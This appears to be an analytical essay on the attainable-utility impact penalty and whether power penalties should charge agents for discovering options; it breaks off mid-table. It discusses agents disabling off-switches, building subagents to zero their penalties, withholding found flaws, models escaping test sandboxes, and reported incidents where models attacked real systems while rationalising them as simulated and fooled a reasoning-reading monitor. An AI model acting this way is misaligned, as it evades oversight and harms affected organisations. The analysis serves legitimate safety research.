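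In the version of AUP that Turner published in 2018, s stands for everything the agent has done and observed so far, and the Q-values come from the agent's own model. At each step, such an agent goes through the same cycle:

1. It makes an observation.
2. It updates its model.
3. It uses the updated model to calculate the Q-values of each action and of doing nothing.
4. It chooses an action.

Suppose the agent sees the cabinet's code in the first stage of a cycle. For the goal of having the cabinet open, its Q-value for doing nothing might rise from 0.0008 to 8.1. The penalty doesn't include this rise, because both Q-values in the formula come from the updated model.

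### The keypad, worked through

The figures in this example are calculated from the definition, not experimental results. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 at every step that begins with the cabinet open. Suppose also that the cabinet stays open once opened, the agent has one attempt at the code, γ is 0.9, and the penalty is not scaled.

If the agent knows the code and enters it now, the rewards start at the next step and are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which comes to 9. If it does nothing for one step, it can still enter the code afterwards, so doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1. The penalty for entering the code is the difference, 0.9.

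Now suppose the agent doesn't know the code but knows that a note beside the keypad contains it. Reading the note takes one step, so reading is worth 8.1. If the note will still be there later, doing nothing is worth 0.9 × 8.1, or 7.29, and the penalty for reading is 0.81. But if a cleaner is about to throw the note away, an agent that does nothing will have to guess the code, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Doing nothing is then worth about 0.0008, and the penalty for reading is about 8.1. The agent learns the same four digits in both cases, but the penalty is ten times as large when it can't read the note later.

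If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the vanishing note contains the code, the penalty for reading it is about 0.08. If the note does contain the code, the agent gains an ability worth 9 for that small penalty. But the penalties add up over many notes. An agent that reads 100 of them, each for a different cabinet, can expect to find one code and incur total penalties of about 8.1.

Finally, suppose the agent picks up a mug to wash it and finds the code written underneath. The agent's model didn't include this possibility, so picking up the mug seemed to affect the cabinet no more than doing nothing, and the penalty was 0. At the next step the agent knows the code, and entering it carries the usual penalty of 0.9.

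The same calculations apply to an acquisition. Suppose the agent knows the code but has no arm, and it can ask a technician to fit one, which takes one step. The technician may be available all week or about to leave for good. There may be only a 1% chance that the technician has an arm that fits. Or the technician may fit an arm when the agent had no idea that anyone would.

| How the agent comes by the ability | Penalty for learning the code | Penalty for getting the arm |
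|---|---|---|
| It can do so at any time | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| It can do so only now | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| It can try only now, with a 1% chance of success | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| It will do so whatever it does now | 0 | 0 |
| It does so by surprise | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ by less than 0.001, and only because an agent without the code can still guess it. AUP therefore doesn't distinguish discovering an option from acquiring one, although it does distinguish gains the agent foresees from gains that surprise it, and gains it must take now from gains it could take later.

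This result depends on using the agent's own model. An agent with a perfect model would already know the code, so it would never be penalized for reading a note, but it would still be penalized for asking a departing technician for an arm.

The discount factor determines how much the chance to wait reduces the penalty. At 0.9, the penalty for a gain available only now is 10 times the penalty for the same gain available at any time. At 0.996, the value that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, the ratio is 250. A farsighted agent loses very little by waiting one step for a gain that will still be available, so AUP barely penalizes learning from a permanently available library but heavily penalizes learning from a book that is about to burn.

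The total penalty also depends on how behavior is divided into actions. If the agent needs a separate step to read each digit of a note that stays put, the four penalties add up to about 2.8, compared with 0.81 for reading the whole note in one step.

Scaling changes the figures much more. Dividing each penalty by the value of doing nothing gives 0.11 for both entering a known code and reading a note that stays, but about 10,000 for reading a note about to vanish. With the departing technician, the calculation would divide by 0, which Turner and colleagues' definition rules out. The extremes come from having only one auxiliary goal. If the designer added 29 goals unrelated to the cabinet, each with an attainable utility of 5, the scaled penalty for reading the vanishing note would be about 0.06.

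Additional auxiliary goals can also make the penalty for using the code larger than the penalty for learning it. Suppose a second auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that begins with the cabinet shut. Learning the code doesn't affect this goal, because the agent can still leave the cabinet alone. Opening the cabinet permanently reduces the goal's attainable utility from 10 to 1, which adds 9 to the penalty. An agent that found the code under the mug would then have a strong reason not to use it. However, this protection requires an auxiliary goal that opening the cabinet would frustrate.

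### When an observation moves the baseline

In the 2018 example that Turner labeled "Bad Priors", an agent is surprised to see a human getting its off-switch ready. The agent is already in the square where it wants to be, and its three auxiliary goals are to be in the left, center and right squares. Before the surprise, disabling the off-switch would have a scaled penalty of only 0.002, but the agent has no reason to disable it.

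Once the human has taken out the off-switch, doing nothing means being switched off and achieving none of the three goals. The agent still has time to disable the switch, which would keep all three goals achievable, so by Turner's calculation the scaled penalty for disabling it rises to 1.9. The agent can gain at most 1 from its own goal, so it does nothing and lets the human switch it off.

The penalty ignored the power that the agent lost when it saw the switch, and Turner wanted this result. If the penalty had compared the agent's prospects with what it used to expect, the agent would have had a reason to make its old expectation come true by disabling the switch. (Other baselines do refer back to earlier states or beliefs, and have problems of their own.)

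Discovering an ability, by contrast, raises the baseline. Before the agent picks up the mug, jamming the lock would have a penalty of about 0.0008, because the agent has almost no chance of opening the cabinet anyway. Once it has seen the code, doing nothing is worth 8.1 and jamming the lock is worth 0, so jamming it has a penalty of 8.1. The agent incurs no penalty for gaining the ability but a large one for giving it up. Designers might have wanted the opposite if the cabinet contains something dangerous.

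On AXRP, Filan described a similar difficulty with physical side effects, taken from work by Victoria Krakovna. An agent opens the front door to go to the store, and the wind will break a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing. Closing the door would save the vase and so change what the agent can attain compared with doing nothing, so the agent would be penalized for closing it. Turner replied that the comparison with doing nothing is meant to let the world, and especially people, respond to what the agent has done, but that it doesn't distinguish a person's response from a gust of wind. He didn't yet know of a clean solution.

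### Can an agent plan its way around the penalty?

An agent that foresaw that learning would move the baseline might try to exploit this by starting a plan that carries a large penalty now and expecting the penalty to shrink later. Turner's 2018 version rules this out with a theorem on dynamic consistency, which means that an agent doesn't expect to change its mind about a plan. If the unit that scales the penalties stays constant, the agent's score for a plan today equals the score it expects to give the same plan at any later step, including the penalties incurred by then. The proof relies on conservation of expected evidence.

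Suppose, for example, that the agent plans to read the note, which has a 1% chance of containing the code, and to enter the code if it finds it. The penalty is 0.081 for reading the note and a further 0.9 for entering the code, so the expected total is 0.09. After the agent reads the note, the total will be 0.981 if the code is there and 0.081 if it isn't, and these average 0.09 when weighted by their probabilities.

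The theorem applies to what the agent expects, and a lucky agent can still incur a much smaller penalty. An agent that knew from the start that the vanishing note held the code would incur 8.1 for reading it and 0.9 for using it, or 9 in total. The lucky agent ends up with the same open cabinet after a penalty of 0.981, and the agent with the mug after a penalty of 0.9. Neither planned to get around the penalty. The theorem therefore gives little assurance to a designer who wants to limit what the agent can do, and not just what it deliberately tries to become able to do.

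### Discoveries made while doing nothing

AUP treats doing nothing as one of the agent's actions, but an agent may keep watching and thinking while its arm is still. Suppose it would work out the code from its records within the next step whether or not it moved. The gain then appears in both Q-values and cancels out. If the designer makes "work out the code" a separate action that takes one step, and the agent knows it will succeed, that action has a penalty of 0.81, like reading a note that stays put. Turner says on AXRP that it is still unclear what makes an action suitable as the "do nothing" action, and some environments don't have one, such as one where the agent always moves forward and must choose a branch at each step.

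Turner's 2018 formula is also limited for agents that discover things by thinking. It calculates attainable utility by searching through every possible plan, however long that would take, so an agent that became better at planning would have the same attainable utility as before. Turner nevertheless conjectured that AUP would heavily penalize general self-improvement, since a better general planning algorithm helps with almost every goal, and would penalize task-specific improvements less, but acknowledged that the formal setup could not yet handle the question. The conjecture is plausible for improvements such as faster hardware, which increase what the agent can do in a given time, if the model includes those effects. It is harder to defend for an improvement that only helps the agent find plans already included in the calculation.

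### Learned values and their errors

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues did not give their agent its auxiliary Q-values. The agent learned them by Q-learning, a method that stores a number for each action in each state and corrects it after every step:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best stored value in the next state − old value)

The learning rate α determines how far each experience moves the stored value. The agent applies the same rule to every auxiliary goal and to its own penalized reward. In the experiments α was 1, so each experience replaced the old value.

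Errors in these values carry over into the penalty. Each auxiliary goal contributes two Q-values, so if each is off by at most δ, the penalty is off by at most 2δ times the number of goals. With 30 goals and errors of up to 0.01, the penalty could be off by up to 0.6. The errors often partly cancel, because an agent that underrates an action may also underrate doing nothing.

A latent option can cause such an error. Suppose an agent starts with stored values of 0 and practices on the keypad over many episodes without ever entering 7351. Its values for entering 7351 and for doing nothing are both still 0, so it calculates a penalty of 0 for entering the code, although the correct penalty is 0.9.

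After opening the cabinet by chance a few times, the agent learns that an open cabinet is worth 10 and that entering 7351 is worth 9. But it doesn't correct its value for doing nothing in front of a shut cabinet until it next does nothing there. In the meantime, the stored values are 9 for entering the code and 0 for doing nothing, so the penalty for entering the code is 9, ten times too large. The agent still incurs no penalty for updating a stored value, but a delay between two updates can make a newly discovered option look like an opportunity that is about to disappear.

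Turner and colleagues prove that these errors vanish in the long run if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action. An agent can do that in a simulator that restarts thousands of times, but not when it has one attempt at a real lock. Turner suggested in 2018 that inaccurate models were unlikely to allow large impacts in practice, because an agent with a terrible model would struggle to have one if it started far from anything powerful. This is reasonable while the agent remains ignorant, but less reassuring if it then makes a lucky discovery.

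If estimates can be wrong, a designer also has to decide whether to preserve an agent's estimated abilities or its real ones. A commenter on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* raised this question about people. Suppose an AI system tries to preserve how well people think they can achieve their goals. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, the system could do so by ensuring that the person can always come to believe the ghosts are happy. But it is hard to say what it would mean to preserve the person's real ability to make ghosts happy, since there are no ghosts.

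Turner added the case of a driver who is about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff. The realization would lower the driver's estimate of what they can achieve. A system that knows more than the driver can predict this drop, and might distract the driver if it is trying to preserve the estimate. AUP avoids this particular incentive by using the agent's own abilities and beliefs, because the agent can't expect its own estimate to fall on average when it learns something.

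### What the experiments tested

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, with auxiliary goals that assigned random rewards to states. In the first three, the agent was supposed to reach a goal square without, respectively, pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumping into a pacing human, or disabling its off-switch. In the fourth, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and was not supposed to put the vase back on the belt. In the fifth, it was supposed to leave alone a pallet on its way to a human.

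| Agent | Crate | Human | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with learned values only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with a perfect model for planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| The same, penalizing only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The learning agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its best current policy for another 2,000. By default it had 30 auxiliary goals, but as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, since otherwise they would have needed an enormous number of random goals to find a relevant one.

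The failure with the off-switch has the same cause as the small penalty for reading a note that stays put. The human shut the agent down only if it failed to disable the switch within two steps. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and γ is 0.996, then disabling the switch at once is worth 250, while doing nothing for one step and then disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, although disabling the switch prevents a loss of 250.

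The AUP agent that planned with a perfect model and penalized both gains and losses passed this test because it looked further ahead. It compared two sequences: taking an action and then doing nothing until the ninth step, and doing nothing throughout. If the action prevents shutdown, the agent is still on at the end of the first sequence and off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large. The agent that penalized only losses looked just as far ahead, but it failed because avoiding shutdown is a gain. For discoveries, looking further ahead means that an opportunity counts as about to disappear earlier. If the cleaner will throw the note away in five steps, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 0.81 for reading it now, but a nine-step comparison gives a penalty about as large as the full value of knowing the code.

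These experiments don't show how AUP handles discoveries an agent makes while in use. The planning agents had perfect models, so they had nothing to discover, and Turner and colleagues evaluated the learning agent's policy after training. Turner later demonstrated AUP in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells in a grid change according to simple rules. On AXRP, Turner recalls that in follow-up work with larger environments, one auxiliary goal was enough, and the agent sometimes did better at its original task than an agent without a penalty.

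### Penalizing the agent's ability to achieve its own goal

In 2020 Turner proposed a different version for very capable agents. Such an agent might become much better at achieving its own goal without changing its measured ability to achieve the auxiliary ones. For example, it could build a machine that restrains it whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal and otherwise leaves it free. Turner therefore replaced the auxiliary goals with the agent's own reward function, because an agent that gains power to achieve its own goal has to become better able to achieve that goal.

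The new version also ignores the reward that an action brings immediately, so that the agent can do its job, and it penalizes only increases in ability. The penalty is

λ × max(V after the action − V after doing nothing, 0) / (V now − Q of doing nothing)

where V is the optimal value for the agent's own goal, averaged over what might happen next. The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step. If that is 0, the agent simply does nothing.

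Suppose the agent's own goal is now to have the cabinet open. Its value at the next step is 10 if it enters a known code and 9 if it does nothing. Dividing the difference of 1 by the 0.9 it would lose by waiting gives a penalty of 1.11λ. Reading a note that stays put has the same penalty, because the difference is 0.9 and the loss from waiting is 0.81. The penalty is also 1.11λ for reading a note that is about to vanish, reading a vanishing note with a 1% chance of containing the code, and asking for an arm. In general, the best available step has a penalty of λ/γ if it brings no more immediate reward than doing nothing. The surprise under the mug still has a penalty of 0.

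This version therefore treats foreseen discoveries and acquisitions alike, as the original does, but no longer distinguishes gains that the agent can postpone from gains that it can't. It also discourages actions that are unlikely to succeed. With λ at 1, the agent would still read a note that it knows contains the code, because the open cabinet is worth far more than the penalties. It would ignore the note with a 1% chance of containing the code unless λ was below about 0.07.

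What the agent can learn without penalty now depends on its job. An agent that designs solar cells would incur a penalty for reading a materials science textbook if that was the best next step towards a better cell, but not for reading the cabinet's code if the cabinet's contents had no bearing on solar cells. That fits Turner's reasoning, because such an agent has no motive to open the cabinet. But designers who worry that somebody else might later give the agent a new goal, or steal the code from its memory, would probably rather penalize it for reading the code than for reading the textbook.

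The new version did better in Turner's test in the off-switch world. The original learning agent disabled the switch for any λ up to 1, but the new one did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. But the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to restrict the first one's future actions. If the restrictions made every action worth the same as doing nothing, all later penalties would be 0, while the second agent pursued the original goal. In 2021, on AXRP, Turner leaned toward thinking there was no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power while it still maximizes a utility function, but he thought some measure of its ability to pursue its main goal might still work.

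## Arguments for and against charging for discovery

AUP penalizes an agent heavily for reading a note that is about to vanish, lightly for reading one that will stay where it is, and not at all for finding a code by surprise. These differences follow from the formula, and nobody chose them because vanishing notes are especially dangerous. Designers who could choose would have to decide whether to charge for discoveries at all, meaning whether to count them in the power penalty. The argument for charging goes like this:

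1. An option is dangerous because the agent may use it.
2. An agent can aim only at what it knows about.
3. So the danger rises when the agent discovers an option.
4. A power penalty should follow the danger.
5. So a power penalty should cover discoveries.

Suppose the cabinet holds a deadly virus, the agent has an arm and one attempt at the code, and the designers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the agent's goal would make it want the cabinet open. Before the agent learns the code, the chance that it opens the cabinet on purpose is 1 in 20 times 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 200,000. After it learns the code, the chance is 1 in 20. If the agent instead knows the code first and then gets an arm, the chance rises from 0 to 1 in 20. If the designers would penalize the agent for getting the arm because of that increase, they need a reason not to penalize it for learning the code, which raises the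 chance by almost the same amount.

### An option is dangerous because the agent may use it

An ability can also do harm without the agent using it. A thief might copy the code from the agent's memory and open the cabinet, or people might give in to the agent's demands because they know it could open the cabinet. Both harms still depend on someone using the code or on the possibility that the agent will. They also require the agent to know the code, so they strengthen the case for charging.

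A more serious objection is that a latent option is dangerous before anyone finds it. Suppose the code is on a note in the building, and there is a 50% chance that the agent will read the note this year. Before it does, the chance that it will open the cabinet on purpose this year is about 2.5%. That chance rises to 5% if the agent reads the note and falls to almost 0 if the year passes without the agent reading it. On this view, whoever left the note there created the danger, and the designers should destroy the note instead of penalizing the agent for reading it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) describes this approach as controlling a system's options, for instance by giving it a computer without internet access.

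Removing an option is better than charging for its discovery, but designers can only remove options they know about. Charging is most attractive when they don't know about the option. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of the company's own tests, mentions the disclosure that prompted it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through an existing software flaw that nobody had known to fix.

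### An agent can aim only at what it knows about

Carlsmith's idea of strategic awareness supports this premise. An AI system has strategic awareness if the models it uses to plan represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real world. Such a system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans well but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

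Carlsmith expects a system to seek power by default when it is pursuing a problematic objective, power would promote that objective, and the system's models allow it to recognize this. He points out that most people will never devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Someone who didn't know about the check wouldn't cross, however much they wanted the money. Carlsmith adds that this part of his argument is among the most likely to mislead, because a system might plan in too loose a sense to justify predicting that it will seek power.

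An agent can also use an option without aiming at it, as when it presses 7351 while wiping the keypad. With 10,000 codes, that kind of accident is too rare to matter much. A more worrying case is an agent that aims at something harmless and, by the same action, does something harmful that it hasn't recognized. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents that seem to be of this kind.

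All four incidents happened during tests of how well Claude models could break into computer systems. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a real connection open. The models used it to get into real organizations' systems. (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a separate incident, in which the testers had deliberately enabled internet access.) The misconfigured connection was a latent option because it was available to the models but their instructions denied it existed.

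Anthropic said in its July report that the models had mostly believed the real systems were part of the exercise. If so, they attacked real systems while intending to attack practice ones. Carter and Garnett disagreed about whether the prisoner's punching in the digits and opening the lock are the same action, and a similar question comes up here. A model may know how to do something described as "get into the next practice system" without knowing that it is about to break into a company. Its belief about the system determines what it is trying to do but doesn't change the harm, which depends on what the system really is. An agent can therefore use a dangerous option without knowing that it has one.

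A defender of charging for discovery could reply that the models did discover that they could reach new systems, and were wrong only about what those systems were. Whether a penalty would cover that discovery depends on its auxiliary goals. *Towards a New Impact Measure* uses goals about the agent's own actions and observations. An agent that can reach a new system can bring about new observations whether or not the system is real, so such a penalty could apply in either case. But if the goals concerned the property of real companies, and the agent was nearly certain that no real company was involved, it would calculate a penalty of almost 0.

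Anthropic's later investigation also cast doubt on how ignorant the models were. Its researchers took the outputs that a model called Claude Mythos 5 had received during one incident and showed each one to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified about 1% as real, attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the rest. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.

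In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model knew about the option but was wrong about whether it had permission, and charging for discovery would not address that mistake.

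The incidents are therefore only partial counterexamples to the premise. Aiming requires some knowledge, but an agent may need to know very little about an option to use it, and it can be hard to say what the agent knows. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. In September the company said its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, since they were based on what the models had said.

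Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, itself a language model, would have caught the incidents. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. A power penalty might fail in the same way if it relied on the agent's own account of what its actions could affect.

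### The danger rises at discovery

Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who learns to hack into bank accounts. Bob is then more likely to consider plans that involve hacking and to carry them out. A company that hires him as a contractor may avoid giving him access to its account, but if Bob becomes a good enough hacker, that precaution may fail without the company knowing.

However, an agent that knows about an option won't necessarily consider using it. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that training would give AI systems a habit of leaving power-seeking out of their plans, much as most people rarely consider plans that involve murder. He thinks this would be great news if it turned out to be easy, but he suspects it would be delicate. The system would have to consistently overlook plans it could recognize as useful.

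Knowledge can also make an agent less dangerous. Turner expected an agent with AUP to become far less likely to take an action once it realized the consequences were big, even if nobody had told it they were bad. An agent that doesn't know what is in the cabinet might open it to look for a stapler. If it learns about the virus, it has a reason to keep the door shut.

The incidents provide some evidence for this, because recognizing that a target was real didn't make either model more dangerous. An unnamed research model eventually recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of bounds and stopped its attack. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with added signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. When they added a plain statement that it was on the real internet,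 it abandoned its original course every time, although in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

One reply is that learning how to do something differs from learning what will happen if one does it. An agent learns how to open the cabinet from the code, and what would happen if it did from a label marked "virus". A designer could charge the agent for learning the code but not for reading the label. But the same fact can teach an agent both, since a label that warns a well-meaning agent away also shows a malicious one where to find a virus.

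Another reply is that information about harm protects people only from agents that care about the harm. Even the research model was unreliable. When Anthropic replayed the incident from the point where the model recognized the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It stopped every time if the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real, and never if they wrote that the internet was simulated. Anthropic concluded that the model's original decision to stop may have been luck.

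A discovery therefore raises the danger if the agent is more likely to use the option on purpose once it knows about it than by accident while it doesn't. With the cabinet, the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 10,000 and the chance of deliberate use is 1 in 20, so the discovery raises the danger at least 500-fold. If accidents were more likely than deliberate use, the discovery would lower the danger.

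### Whether a penalty should follow the danger

Even if a discovery makes an agent more dangerous, penalizing the agent for it may do no good. A penalty works by changing what the agent chooses, and an agent that picks up a mug and happens to find the code under it did not choose to find the code. Penalizing it afterwards can't affect whether it picks up that mug. Designers could respond to the danger in other ways, such as changing the code.

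The reply depends on whether the agent learns from penalties. If designers train an agent over many episodes and penalize it whenever it finds a code, it may learn to avoid the places where codes turn up, even if each discovery was a surprise. That could be worthwhile in an office full of passwords. It would be harmful if the codes turned up at random, because the agent would learn to leave all the mugs unwashed.

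Penalizing the agent for using what it has learned but not for learning it, which might seem simpler, works only if the penalty for use is large enough. In the example with one auxiliary goal, AUP penalized the agent just 0.9 for entering a code it already knew, but about 8.1 for reading the vanishing note. An agent that had learned the code without penalty might well accept a penalty of 0.9 to use it.

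Carlsmith's distinction between full and practical alignment helps explain what a charge for discovery could add. A fully aligned system never misbehaves because of problems with its objectives, whatever information it receives. A practically aligned system behaves well given the information it will actually receive, but might misbehave given other information. Designers have no safety reason to keep the code from a fully aligned agent. Charging for discovery could help with a practically aligned agent by giving it a reason to avoid information that it would misuse. Carlsmith considers it a warning sign if there are any circumstances in which a system would seize power, but he says that practical alignment is what people ultimately care about.

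The power an agent gains also may not match the danger, since learning the code may add as much power when the cabinet holds paper clips as when it holds a virus. Anyone who wants the penalty to match the danger should therefore object to penalizing many acquisitions too. The usual defense of penalizing power in general is that designers can't list all the dangerous things an agent might do, and that reason applies to discoveries as much as to acquisitions.

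### A discovery changes nothing outside the agent

Opponents of charging can point out that when the agent learns the code, the cabinet is still shut, the virus is still inside and nobody is worse off. If a penalty is meant to limit what an agent does to the world, the agent has not yet done anything to penalize.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* rejects this way of thinking about impact. Turner attributed earlier difficulties to the focus on "effects on the world", which is why AUP looks at what the agent can achieve. By that standard, an agent that works out and adopts a better general algorithm has already had a large impact. Carlsmith likewise lists unauthorized sources of information, along with money and computing power, among the things a power-seeking system might try to get.

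Opponents of charging for discovery also have to separate what an agent knows from what it is made of. They can't simply ignore every change to the agent, because a robot's arm is part of the robot and the penalty would then ignore the technician's visit. For software, the distinction can be arbitrary. A program might store the cabinet's code in its working memory, in a file of notes or in another program that it consults. The working memory looks like knowledge and the other program looks like a tool, but the agent can open the cabinet just as easily in all three cases.

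The objection does identify a practical difference. People can see a new arm and unbolt it, but they may not notice that an agent has learned something. They also can't easily make it forget, though they might be able to restore an earlier copy of a program if they knew when it had learned the code. These difficulties make it harder to charge accurately for a discovery, but they don't make the discovery safer.

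### Competence depends on learning

Almost everything useful that an agent learns lets it do more. According to Carlsmith, strategic awareness is closely related to the basic ability to understand a situation, interact with other people and recognize available routes to a goal. That is his main reason for expecting companies and governments to want AI systems that have it. An agent that is good at finding a way to finish a project on time will probably also be good at finding a way around a lock. A charge that discouraged it from developing that skill would make it worse at both.

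Suppose an agent's work involves 1,000 documents, one of which contains the code, and each document it reads adds 0.01 to its expected reward. If the designer charges 0.02 for each document, the agent reads none of them and forgoes a total reward of 10. If the designer charges 0.005, it reads them all, including the one with the code. To charge only for that document, the designer would have to know which one it is, and could then remove it instead. The agent's own estimates could identify the document, but only if the agent can guess what a document contains before reading it.

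A charge could still help if designers recognize a kind of dangerous knowledge without knowing every instance of it. For example, they might charge an agent for reading lists of passwords but not textbooks. Carlsmith makes a similar suggestion about skills. A system that is good at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous than one good at all of them, and about as useful for curing cancer.

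He also gives reasons to doubt that designers could keep an agent's knowledge so narrow. A sophisticated system might infer something strategically important from information that its suppliers thought harmless. Developers often train systems on huge amounts of text from the internet, which makes it hard to keep them ignorant of their situation. General systems also have practical advantages. A factory with general-purpose robots can change its product without buying new ones, and one assistant that handles email, scheduling and travel is easier to work with than three separate ones. If charging made agents noticeably less capable, developers competing to build the best ones would have a strong incentive to drop the charge.

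Charging for discovery also gives an agent a reason not to investigate. Suppose an agent needs to find out whether a valve empties a tank into a river. If finding out would count as gaining the ability to pollute the river, the agent might skip the check, open the valve and pollute the river by accident. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, and a charge for finding out would discourage such tests further. Designers could answer that they don't want agents to investigate some things, such as the code to a cabinet containing a virus, and that they could exempt safety checks from the charge. But an agent often can't tell in advance whether a check will reveal a hazard to avoid or an opportunity to exploit.

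### Discoveries that help the people in charge

Suppose an agent finds a flaw in its employer's software and reports it, and the employer fixes it. Exploiting the flaw was a latent option, which the agent discovered when it found the flaw. The fix leaves both the agent and any intruder with one fewer option than they had before the search. Charging the agent for the discovery would discourage the search that led to the fix.

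Charging for discovery could also mislead the people who test AI systems. Anthropic uses benchmarks that measure how well its models find new flaws in software, partly to design suitable safeguards. An agent that had learned to avoid finding flaws would do badly on such a test, and its developers might underestimate what it could do if somebody removed the charge.

AUP can discourage an agent from reporting what it finds, as well as from searching. Suppose the agent that finds the cabinet's code under the mug could tell the owner, who would change the code before the agent's next step. Telling the owner would have a penalty of about 8.1, and so would jamming the lock, because either would leave the agent with little or no chance of opening the cabinet. Keeping quiet would have a penalty of 0. A version that penalized only gains would not penalize telling the owner, but it would also stop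 discouraging the agent from jamming the lock.

A defender of charging can reply that a newly discovered flaw helps nobody until the agent reports it. OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw and used it to get out of their test environment. If they had reported it instead of using it, the discovery could have made the environment more secure. Designers might therefore prefer to penalize using a flaw or keeping it secret. Use can be visible, but an agent that finds a flaw and keeps quiet may look the same as one that has found nothing. A charge for discovery would apply before the agent decided what to do with the flaw, provided that something could detect the discovery.

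A large enough reward for reporting flaws could make up for the charge for discovering them, so an agent that found a flaw would do best by reporting it. But the agent might also have a reason to create flaws and report them, so the designers would need a way to check where each flaw came from.

### Agents with poor models

Turner guessed in 2018 that an agent with a terrible model is unlikely to have a large impact, assuming nobody had put it near "means of great impact" to begin with. If ignorant agents are safe, designers might not need to worry about penalties that miss options an agent hasn't discovered, but Turner's guess doesn't cover agents that start out near such means.

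The guess is plausible for an agent that starts many steps from a disaster. If causing the disaster takes 20 steps, and only one of ten actions is right at each step, an agent that acts at random has a 1 in 10^20 chance of causing it. But if the agent starts at a control panel, pressing one button may be enough. The table compares an agent that acts at random with one that knows what all its actions do and has a 5% chance of wanting the disaster.

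| What it takes to cause the disaster | Ignorant agent, acting at random | Informed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing one of ten buttons | 10% | 5% |
| Entering a four-digit code at the first attempt | 0.01% | 5% |
| Choosing the right one of ten actions 20 times in a row | 1 in 10^20 | 5% |

Learning what everything does raises the danger enormously for the agent that needs 20 steps, but halves it for the agent at the control panel. When an agent is close to the means of great impact, a charge for discovery could therefore discourage the learning that would prevent an accident. This depends on how much the designers trust the agent's goals. If the chance of a bad goal were 20%, learning would double the danger even for the agent at the control panel.

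Carlsmith's example of an AI system that runs an electrical grid shows how an agent can start near such means. During certain storms, a problem with its objectives makes the system send electricity to one town and not to another. It may cause a great deal of harm without trying to gain power or discovering anything new. Carlsmith argues that the harm from systems that don't seek power "is more easily limited by the power they already have". That limit is much less reassuring for a system that runs a grid than for a program that sorts email.

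Turner also expected AUP to be harder to make work for less intelligent agents, which might not understand how their abilities to achieve different goals are connected. If so, the penalty would be least reliable for the agents that are supposed to be safe because they are incompetent. The worst case might be an agent of intermediate ability, which could reach something dangerous but not calculate the penalty correctly.

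In the 2026 incidents, the AI models were highly capable but reasoned badly about whether the systems they were accessing were real and whether they had permission. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run and between them got into several real systems. Turner's guess concerns agents with terrible models of the world, so these incidents don't refute it. They do show that an agent can understand the world well enough to cause harm but not well enough to recognize that harm.

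The incidents also show how hard it can be to tell where an agent starts. Neither Anthropic nor the company that built the tests knew about the open connection. Judging by the instructions they gave the models, both would have said the models were far from any means of great impact. Designers who rely on an agent's ignorance therefore need to know what the agent can reach, and the designers themselves may have latent options they haven't discovered.

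## Ways to charge, or not charge, for a discovery

As a compromise, designers could penalize an agent for the power it gains from changes in the world but not for the power it gains by learning. They would then have to divide each gain into those two parts. This is easy if only the world or only the agent's knowledge changes, but if both change, the division can depend on which change they count first.

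### Dividing a gain between the world and the agent's knowledge

Let V(world, model) be the reward the agent can expect in a given world from the best plan it can make with a given model. Suppose that over a month the world changes from w to w′ and the agent's model changes from m to m′. One can write the total gain as two steps, in either order:

World first: [V(w′, m) − V(w, m)] + [V(w′, m′) − V(w′, m)]

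Model first: [V(w, m′) − V(w, m)] + [V(w′, m′) − V(w, m′)]

Both lines have the same total. In each, the bracket where w changes is the part due to the world, and the bracket where m changes is the part due to knowledge.

Suppose the agent starts the month with neither an arm nor the cabinet's code and ends with both. With the auxiliary goal, discount factor and single attempt from the AUP example, having both is worth 9. The arm alone is worth 0.0009, because the agent could guess the code, and the code alone is worth nothing.

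| Order | Part due to the arm | Part due to the code |
|---|---|---|
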